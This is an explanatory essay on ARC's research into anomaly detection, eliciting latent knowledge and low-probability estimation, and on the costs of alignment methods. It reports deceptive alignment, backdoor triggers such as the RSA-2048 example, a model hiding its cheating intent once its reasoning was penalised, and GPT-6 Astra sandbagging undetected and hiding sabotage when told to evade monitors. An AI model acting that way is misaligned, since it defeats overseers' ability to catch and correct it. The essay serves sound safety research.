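A simple test for prime numbers shows how one result can have two explanations. The test accepts a number n if dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Every odd prime passes, by a theorem of Fermat's. But 341, which is 11 × 31, passes too. Dividing 2^10 = 1,024 by 341 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing any power of 2^10, including 2^340. The program does the same kind of arithmetic on 341 as on the prime 347, so watching its steps isn't enough to see that 341 passed for an unusual reason. One has to understand why primes pass. Whether a program can distinguish such reasons efficiently in general is the subject of the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish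 different mechanisms?*

A real explanation would have many parts, and developers wouldn't know which of them involve tampering. ARC plans to choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of training cases involving tampering. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the cases where the diamond appears safe. The detector flags a new case if some plausibly good set leaves it unexplained. The invented figures below show the result when ε is 0.1%.

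| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Flagged in a new case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 94.9% | No | No |
| The locks stop a robber | 5% | No | No |
| An unusual defence stops a robber | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has tampered with the sensors | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |

The detector catches the tampering but flags an unusual defence just as readily. The Alignment Research Center considers this a severe problem, because people would want a highly capable AI precisely for defences that nobody has tried. One possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Both give normal readings after any successful defence, old or new, because the diamond is safe, but tampering produces normal readings without that shared cause. A detector could look for the earliest point where the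 causes of the two readings meet, and check whether the causes in a new case pass through it.

The plan also needs an exact definition of an explanation, which the next section discusses, and a way to find explanations automatically. ARC thought there was a good chance that no method could find them. In the examples where its own ideas for finding them failed, training apparently couldn't produce an honest reporter even when given the correct answers. ARC called these examples good candidates for cases where no approach to ELK would work. A proof that no approach works for a predictor that training could really produce would be an obstruction.

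### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for a little over a year and explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that he became sceptical of its plans. ARC recommended his posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. His main criticisms of anomaly detection are in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025).

Matolcsi first asks what would count as the usual reason. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so that the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any definition would treat this as normal and still treat tampering as abnormal if the training cases included no nanobots. He suspects even a new type of drill could set off the alarm, while his former colleagues expected false alarms only in stranger situations. He isn't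 sure this disagreement means anything, because nobody has an algorithm that could settle it.

ARC's answer to the nanobot case is that tampering is fragile. If the AI has tampered with two cameras and someone deletes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty room. Deleting half of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he gives cases where it would fail:

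- The robber may be the one tampering. If the AI protects both cameras from him, deleting half of its actions leaves one camera unprotected and the pictures disagree. The detector would then flag an AI that was doing its job. ARC accepts this point and has no solution.
- The AI may hire people to tamper with the cameras. Deleting part of what it did to hire them probably prevents all of the tampering or none of it, so the pictures still agree.

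Trying every combination of deleted actions would also take too long, since fifty actions have about 10^15 combinations. Matolcsi is less worried about this because an efficient search might be good enough.

ARC also hoped that anomaly detection would catch deceptive alignment. Matolcsi replies that a deceptively aligned AI may behave well in training because this helps it gain power later. If it eventually turns on people because that has become the better way to gain power, it is still acting for its usual reason. A narrower definition of "usual" might catch the change but would probably cause more false alarms.

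Matolcsi is pessimistic even about an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted program defines the right answer. The detector has to flag when a fast model's answer is different, without running the slow program. For example, the trusted program might choose chess moves by searching every possible continuation, while the fast model is a neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how parts of the network would correspond to parts of the search. Without such a correspondence, he doesn't see how the detector could use the trusted program.

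In 2026, a researcher at ARC, speaking only for himself, wrote that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He worries most that nobody knows what an algorithm for it would look like. He can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly deprioritized the idea. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan from outside ARC, proposes some concrete conjectures, and proving or refuting them would be progress. Exact statements would also help sceptics, because the idea is still too vague for anyone to prove it impossible.

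### Experiments with current models

Eliciting knowledge from today's language models has gone considerably better. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. It then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise correct answers in prompts without Bob. Accuracy was measured by how well scores separated true answers from false ones. With Bob in the prompt, the best probe closed 89% of the accuracy gap between the model's untruthful and truthful behaviour, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

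In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, adapted its replies to the user's gender but denied knowing it. Writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue was among the most effective ways to reveal the secret. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

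These results show that fairly simple tools can sometimes recover what a model knows even when it answers falsely. But the models learned to lie or keep secrets through extra training, and they hid facts that people could easily understand. The counterexamples to ELK proposals concern predictors whose knowledge is harder to translate than human beliefs are to predict. The Alignment Research Center says that existing models don't pose hard cases of ELK, so results from them can't show that a method meets the worst-case requirement or that no method can.

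Experiments are more informative about whether anyone needs a worst-case solution. According to Christiano and colleagues, people who are optimistic about alignment in practice seem to believe either that reporters trained on easy questions will stay honest on hard ones, or that weaker AI systems, which people can still check, will help solve the problem before it becomes serious. Researchers can test the first belief by measuring how much worse probes do on harder questions, as in the fall from 89% to 75%, and whether the difference grows as models become more capable.

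Such a test needs correct answers to compare with the reporter's, and nobody has them in the cases that matter most. Researchers can imitate those cases by withholding answers from the people who train the reporter, but the test can still only include questions that somebody could answer.

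## Explaining neural networks well enough to predict rare failures

ARC's plan for detecting tampering depends on explaining why a model usually behaves well, in a form that a program can use. ARC has put that plan on hold and now works mainly on the explanations. It also has a clearer way to judge them, by whether a program can use an explanation to estimate how often the model will fail, even when failures are too rare to appear in any feasible amount of testing.

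### Why tests can't measure rare failures

*Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives an example. Developers have a catastrophe detector, a program that checks whether an output is catastrophic, but can run it on a model's answers to only 10,000 inputs. This test will probably find no failures whether the model fails on one input in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Yet over a billion uses, the first model would fail about 10,000 times and the second probably wouldn't fail at all.

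A failure that is rare in testing can also become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Knowing how a model works can let us estimate the probability of failures too rare to observe by sampling. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a detector raises an alarm only when three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold on one input in 10^18. We can estimate this by measuring each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results, which takes about three million samples instead of the roughly 10^18 needed to see all three hold together.

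Developers could then use a program to search for kinds of input on which the estimated chance of a catastrophe is high, and train the model to lower that estimate. They wouldn't need to see a catastrophe first. ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations, which might be as large as the model.

### Two bets

In 2026, Christiano described the plan as resting mainly on two bets:

- Every computational regularity has a good explanation.
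- Finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity in the first place.

He thinks the first is very likely true. Computational experiments often surprise the people who run them. Simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search program might succeed far more often than expected. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the process well enough to calculate roughly the result they observed.

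Neural networks are the big exception. Anyone can give GPT-5.6 a thousand random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from other computations only in being far more complicated.

He gives the second bet less than even odds. His main evidence for it is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent (adjusting a model's weights in many small steps) now finds much more complicated phenomena, so it might find the explanations too. This evidence has the same bias as the record of theoretical computer science, since mathematicians tend to work on things they have some hope of explaining.

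### Can there be outrageous coincidences?

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a "no-coincidence principle", which says that anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect to find out why, even though nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common.

Some apparent coincidences have reasons. Below 100, 13 primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and only 11 leave a remainder of 1. The first group usually stays ahead as the numbers grow. Roughly, the two groups balance only if squares of primes are also counted, at half weight. Every square of an odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so that group tends to have fewer primes. Mathematicians find this explanation convincing, but they can prove the bias only by assuming strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

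The principle as stated is too vague to refute, so Eric Neyman proposed an exact version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a string of the same length, with no two inputs sharing an output. A circuit on 3n bits has the suspicious property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

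Let n be 20. About a trillion (2^40) of the 60-bit inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these has about a one in a million (2^−20) chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros, so there should be about a million such cases. The chance that there are none is

(1 − 2^(−20))^(2^40) ≈ e^(−2^20),

or about one in 10^455,000. There are at most about 10^70,000 circuits of the size that Neyman suggests, so luck alone shouldn't produce even one with this property.

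Some circuits have it anyway. One that flips every bit turns 20 final zeros into 20 final ones. Neyman conjectures that every circuit with the property has some such structure, and that a short hint can point it out. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some hint of polynomial length makes the checker accept;
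- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

A hint can be much weaker than a proof. For example, a 60-bit circuit that leaves its first 20 bits unchanged and shuffles the other 40 has about a 37% chance of having the property, so the property is no longer surprising. A checker that accepts this structure as a hint will also accept many similar circuits that lack the property. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are extremely rare. If the checker had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

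### What a refutation would mean

The Alignment Research Center says that a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. The conjecture is true if NP equals coNP, so an unconditional refutation would also prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. A realistic refutation would therefore have to depend on a hardness assumption.

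A proof is unlikely too. Neyman suspects that the usual axioms of mathematics can't rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. At best, supporters could find a particular checker that nobody manages to defeat. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so critics could refute it by refuting one of those.

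A refutation might also show only that the conjecture was badly worded. Neyman's first version concerned circuits that always output 1, and a checker could satisfy it by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without needing any explanation. He admits that the current version may have a similar flaw.

Matolcsi doubts the principle itself. His example is the Hadamard conjecture, according to which every multiple of four has a square grid of 1s and −1s, with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but people at ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it. He says the principle therefore commits ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.

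Neyman's conjecture also covers only the first bet, that explanations exist. Even if every circuit had one, finding it could take far longer than training a network.

### Doing at least as well as sampling

ARC's matching sampling principle is closer to what developers need. The principle is that, for any type of network, a program that reads the weights and a short explanation can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling N inputs gives an average squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. For example, with 10,000 samples and a standard deviation of 5, the typical error is 0.05.

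An explanation could state the average output without explaining it. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center requires the program to estimate the average output in different contexts, drawn at random. The explanation can be only about as long as the list of weights, so it is too short to list the average for every context.

The program must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't defined exactly. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, says his rule of thumb is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen is like behaviour you have seen. He illustrates this with prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) over all numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion).

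Suppose someone checks 100 numbers at random and finds 60 values of +1 and 40 of −1, which add up to 20.

| Method | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | They resemble the checked ones | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| Mechanistic | +1 and −1 are equally common, and no value is evidence about another | 20/2^30 ≈ 0.00000002 |

The mechanistic estimate starts at zero, and each checked number changes it by only about a billionth. It is much more accurate than sampling here because the true average is very close to zero. But if λ were +1 for every number, sampling would reveal this almost immediately, while the mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^30 after 100 checks. To do better, the program would need an explanation of the pattern.

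This caution is useful if a model may be deceptive. The model might give a hundred good answers only because it recognises that it is being tested, and a mechanistic program doesn't treat them as evidence about the model's other answers.

ARC claims only to match sampling because some facts have no explanation beyond luck. Suppose a circuit's output depends on only ten of its input bits, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those bits. Even if the program is given an explanation of why the other bits don't matter, it still has to check the combinations to find that percentage. If it has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling.

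Matching the accuracy of sampling would not help with rare failures, though. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million and developers can test only 10,000 samples. Sampling would typically misestimate the failure rate by about one in 100,000. A program that always estimates a failure rate of zero would be off by only one in a million, so it beats sampling despite being useless. ARC hopes that a program that uses a network's structure to match sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on trained networks, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

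### Results for random networks

ARC's best results so far are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest types of neural network. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents cumulant propagation, a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method summarises the likely values in each layer with a few numbers called cumulants, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. The first cumulants are the averages, and the next are the variances and covariances. Higher ones measure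 how far the values depart from a bell curve.

A tiny network illustrates this. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). Each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
2. The next neuron subtracts the second from the first. The difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682.
3. That neuron applies ReLU to the difference. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.329.

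The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. It is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when x₁ and x₂ are both negative. Higher cumulants would correct some of this error. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of values, which usually brings the total much closer to a bell curve, so a few cumulants are often enough.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, their best method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof assumes that each neuron applies a polynomial function, but the method also worked in experiments with ReLU networks, whose neurons don't. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more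 than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

The method does less well on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant it tracks. If K is 3, doubling the number of layers could make that error eight times larger.

These results are a clear improvement on ARC's earlier attempt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods on small trained language models. The method closest to ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, which picks inputs where the rare event is more likely and then corrects for this. The 2026 comparison is easier because the networks are random rather than trained and the baseline is ordinary sampling rather than importance sampling.

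In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites the public to improve on ARC's methods. According to *ARC's research agenda*, a critical post by an outside mathematician, contestants compete for at least $100,000 in prizes by estimating the average output of random networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. These networks are deeper than the four-layer ones in the main experiment. The contest was still running when the post appeared, so there were no final results to show how much ARC's methods can be improved.

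### Why trained networks are harder

In a random network, high-order cumulants are usually small enough to ignore. Training adjusts the weights to perform a task, so it can make these cumulants large. For example, let a and b each be +1 or −1 at random, and let c = a × b. Any two of the three numbers are independent, so a program that tracks only averages and covariances would treat all three as independent. It would estimate a 1/8 chance that all three are +1, but the true chance is 1/4, because c must be +1 whenever a and b are. It would also estimate a 1/8 chance that all three are −1, which can't happen.

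Christiano says in the comments on his 2026 post *Returning to ARC* that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says that explaining these would be a huge milestone. One commenter claims to have calculated the accuracy of several AlgZoo models exactly from their weights, including one with 432 parameters, but he has kept the code private, so outsiders can't check this.

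ARC has made some progress on networks with two layers of weights where training changes only the second layer. These networks are far simpler than a trillion-parameter language model.

Reading the finished weights may never be enough to explain a neural network, because obfuscation could hide its workings from every efficient program. ARC therefore wants to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

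In a second version of the Alignment Research Center's principle, every training algorithm should have an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it, has access to the same random choices, and takes time at most proportional to the training time. If a developer tried a million random networks and kept the one with the strangest behaviour, nobody could efficiently work that out from the chosen network alone, but the explaining algorithm could detect it because it ran during the search.

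This approach only works if the explaining algorithm is used from the start of training. Matolcsi raises the case of a company still building on a base model it trained years earlier without the algorithm. He thinks ARC would accept that this could be fatal to the plan, and might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

ARC also doesn't know how to turn structure into a useful explanation. Winer at ARC says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

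### Which facts need an explanation?

In 2025, Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model that reads "Barack" will probably continue with "Obama". The full reason involves American politics, but the model just learned a pattern in its training data. To explain the model, we have to assume some facts like this without explaining them. But if we could also assume that "the model behaves well when asked to", the explanation would be useless for finding deception.

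ARC's idea at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what mattered most. Matolcsi didn't see how to define that reward. Suppose a model represents the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better, so the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory without finding the deception. He gave the ambitious plan roughly a 0% chance of working, and says others at ARC usually gave it 10–20%.

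Christiano answered in 2026 that the plan had changed. In 2025, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, as brute facts. He agrees that this was worrying, because ARC had no clear reason not to treat the model's honesty as a brute fact too. ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. If losing its queen makes a chess program 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, ARC should be able to predict that figure from the two programs and the rules, more accurately than it could by using the same amount of computation to play games.

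Brute facts are then needed only for data from the outside world, since analysis can't reveal, for example, how often people ask for help with homework. Even there, Christiano doesn't draw a sharp line around which facts may be assumed, but he wants explanations to assume the simplest facts they can. A few parameters are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple assumptions wouldn't choose it.

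He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which details deserve an explanation. The explanation covers the structure the model has learned, and the estimating program handles random details by computing for longer.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it. Christiano's answer makes the plan much easier to test, because a single trained network that could not be explained, even in a purely computational setting, would count against it. But Christiano concedes that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

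The division between model and data has a weakness too. Winer thinks sampling is a safe way to learn about the data, because training may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped the outside world that way. *ARC's research agenda* objects that AI systems now produce much of what other AI systems read, especially when agents work together. The data assumed to be safe could therefore include a deceptive model's output.

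### Triggers that nobody can sample

Matolcsi has separate objections to estimating low probabilities. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur in 8 out of a trillion prompts. If they always occur together, the rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write, so studying the model may not be enough to estimate it.

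ARC's usual reply was that its estimates only need to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what this means for a probability that the model never considers, and says he still can't explain it.

A deceptive model could also misbehave only on a trigger that no test would include. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. If someone eventually factors it, the AI can check the answer by multiplying. Before then, a randomly generated test input has less than one chance in 10^300 of including the factors. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be too close to zero for training against it to help. ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method for this case. In 2025, Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

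Christiano's comments in 2026 suggest a partial answer. He wants to estimate how a model would behave in situations that developers can't create in the laboratory. Developers could then ask what the model would do if it saw the correct factors of RSA-2048, and the tiny chance of guessing them would no longer matter. But they would first have to think of asking about RSA-2048, or learn from the explanation that the model checks for its factors.

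Matolcsi's last example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you". He thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible because there are so many routes to that ending. ARC's principle requires only an estimate at least as good as sampling could give with the same computation. That can be a very low standard when the event is rare, as the program that always answers "never" shows.

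### Christiano's odds

Christiano gave these estimates when he returned to lead ARC in 2026:

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
| ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its work obsolete | About 10% |
| If ARC is going to fail, it finds out within 6–12 months | "Significant" |

He expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. The 10% isn't directly comparable with the 25–50% he gave in 2021 for finding a strategy that appears to work, because the new goal includes working tools and a deadline.

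In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, one reader objected that existing methods already fail to align existing systems, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will keep working. Christiano replied that by a method "breaking down" he means that developers can no longer use it to get competitive work from an AI without the AI taking over. Today's methods could meet that standard and still produce systems that often misbehave. He also thinks it fairly likely that an AI will take over even if the methods could have worked, because developers will apply them badly. The commenter still doubted that any current alignment technique could work for much more capable systems.

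Another commenter argued that even a complete explanation of a model can't show whether it is aligned, because alignment depends on what people meant and what happens in the world. Replying to a similar question, Christiano said that ARC is starting with computations, where it can define every question exactly. He admits that his account of how to refer to something like the diamond itself, not just its appearance on camera, is far from complete. Explaining neural networks would therefore leave part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge unsolved.

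A third commenter thought the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but has little to do with whether P = NP. Neyman's conjecture would follow from NP = coNP, but ARC doesn't need anything that strong. ARC needs explanations only for networks that some training process has already found, and it can observe that process.

Christiano says ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself. Researchers can test a method against this standard by measuring how quickly the time needed to find an explanation grows as networks get larger. If every method ARC tried became too slow, ARC would have good reason to stop, but faster methods might still exist. Showing a fundamental obstruction would require an argument that, for some networks developers can train, no one could find an explanation in a time comparable to training,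 even by observing the entire training process.

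## What alignment costs and whether the cost can shrink

ARC would give up on a method of explanation if its cost grew faster than the cost of training. Developers already pay for safety in other ways, and for these the evidence consists mostly of measurements, not proofs. There are four kinds of cost:

- lost capability, when a model does worse at useful tasks after safety training, or a safer design excludes a useful technique
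- extra computation, for instance to run a monitor alongside the model
- research effort, the work of finding and fixing alignment failures in each new system
- delay, when a developer holds back training or a release

Developers can often trade one drawback of alignment for another. For example, they can use more computation to recover lost capability, or delay a model's release to give researchers time to find a fix with smaller drawbacks.

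If a method lowers a model's performance by 30%, the least damaging method that achieves the same result lowers it by at most 30%, and might lower it by only 1%. A measured loss is therefore an upper bound on the necessary loss. To show that there is an obstruction, we need a lower bound, which is an argument that every method, including those nobody has tried, lowers performance by at least a certain amount.

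The bound also applies only to what the method achieves. If safety training only teaches a model to refuse harmful questions, making sure that a model never turns against its operators could cost much more.

### Accuracy lost in safety training

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. Training them to do this makes them better at mathematics and science, but it can also make them more willing to answer harmful questions, so developers often add safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples, then tested it on three mathematics and science benchmarks and 1,000 harmful questions.

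| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. It took only about ten minutes on eight graphics processors. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training.

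Four months later, Xue and Mirzasoleiman largely avoided it by training with LoRA, an existing technique, on the same kind of refusal data (*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, 2025). Ordinary training can change every weight in a model, while LoRA freezes the weights and learns a small correction to them. In its simplest form, the correction to a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 weights is the product of one column and one row, so training adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. LoRA made three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as ordinary training did and kept their accuracy close to the original, though it fell slightly in some tests and rose in others.

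The technique worked less well on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. To explain this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose that a small correction does little damage if refusing requires a simple change and the ability being preserved requires a complex one.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the data instead. They suspected that safety examples do damage because other models wrote them, so they had the model rephrase the examples before training on them. A smaller version of s1.1 had an average accuracy of 57.8% before safety training. Training on the original short refusals reduced this to 18.5%, while training on the rephrased ones reduced it to 48.7%. The rephrased examples also left the model slightly less safe than the originals did, with safe answers 96.3% of the time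 instead of 99.5%. With another set of examples, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 points of accuracy.

These studies don't settle whether the remaining loss is necessary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows safety training, and notes that a slight loss remained after earlier attempts to remove it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) says the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Putting "inevitably" in the definition can't settle whether the loss is avoidable. *SAVeR²* (2026) has a better definition, which equates the tax with the drop in reasoning performance, so a model that reasons at least as well after safety training has no safety tax.

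Even a method with zero tax would not quite be competitive in Christiano's sense, because he compares an aligned system with the best one developers could have built with the same resources, and they could have put the resources used for safety into more reasoning training. The studies also mainly test whether models refuse harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so their results don't show that a secure method would have a low tax.

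### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can also lose capability by deciding not to use a technique. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a weaker model that read its reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only its actions.

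Baker and colleagues then penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable and reduced its cheating, but with more training it continued to cheat and its reasoning no longer showed the intent. They suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training the reasoning directly, even when such training would improve the model.

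Network design involves a similar choice. A standard reasoning model writes each step as text and reads it back before taking the next. A looped model passes its internal signals through some of its layers several times before writing anything, so part of its reasoning never becomes text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used loops in part of GPT-6 Astra, and that looped models in some studies matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

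A developer who avoided loops would then need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance. If that ratio held at every size, at least half of the developer's computation would always go to keeping the reasoning readable, which would fail Christiano's sublinear condition. But the ratio compares only two designs, and somebody may find a third that is both efficient and readable.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of loops to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. Christiano had this competitive pressure in mind when he asked for methods that don't rule out particular techniques.

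OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's launch, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. It is unclear how much the loops contributed to the difficulty of monitoring Astra, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a developer could give up loops and still lose readable reasoning.

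Developers may be able to recover some readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model's reasoning to retain information about its output, without specifying what monitors will look for. The method helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks, even for models whose reasoning had not been damaged. Methods like this could reduce the cost of monitoring, if models don't learn to get around them as Baker's model did.

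### The computation a safeguard needs

The clearest example of alignment's overhead falling is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' queries.

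A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that kind of system with three newer designs.

| Design | Extra computation, relative to the older design |
|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 27.8% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a larger classifier | 3.5% |

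If the first row corresponds to the 23.7% overhead measured in 2025, the last row corresponds to about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar figure, roughly 1%. The overhead needed in 2025 was therefore at most about 1/24 of what Anthropic measured, but nobody could have known this from the measurement.

The first two-stage design and other efficiency improvements cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which reads signals the model has already computed, cut it by another factor of about eight. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe can therefore check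 all traffic, and it passes only about 5.5% to the second stage.

The probe's computation also appears to grow sublinearly with the model's. In a standard language model with L layers of width d, the computation per token grows roughly as L × d², while a probe that reads every layer needs about 2 × L × d operations. If both L and d double, the model needs eight times as much computation and the probe four times as much. When L and d grow in proportion like this, the probe's computation grows as C^(2/3), where C is the model's.

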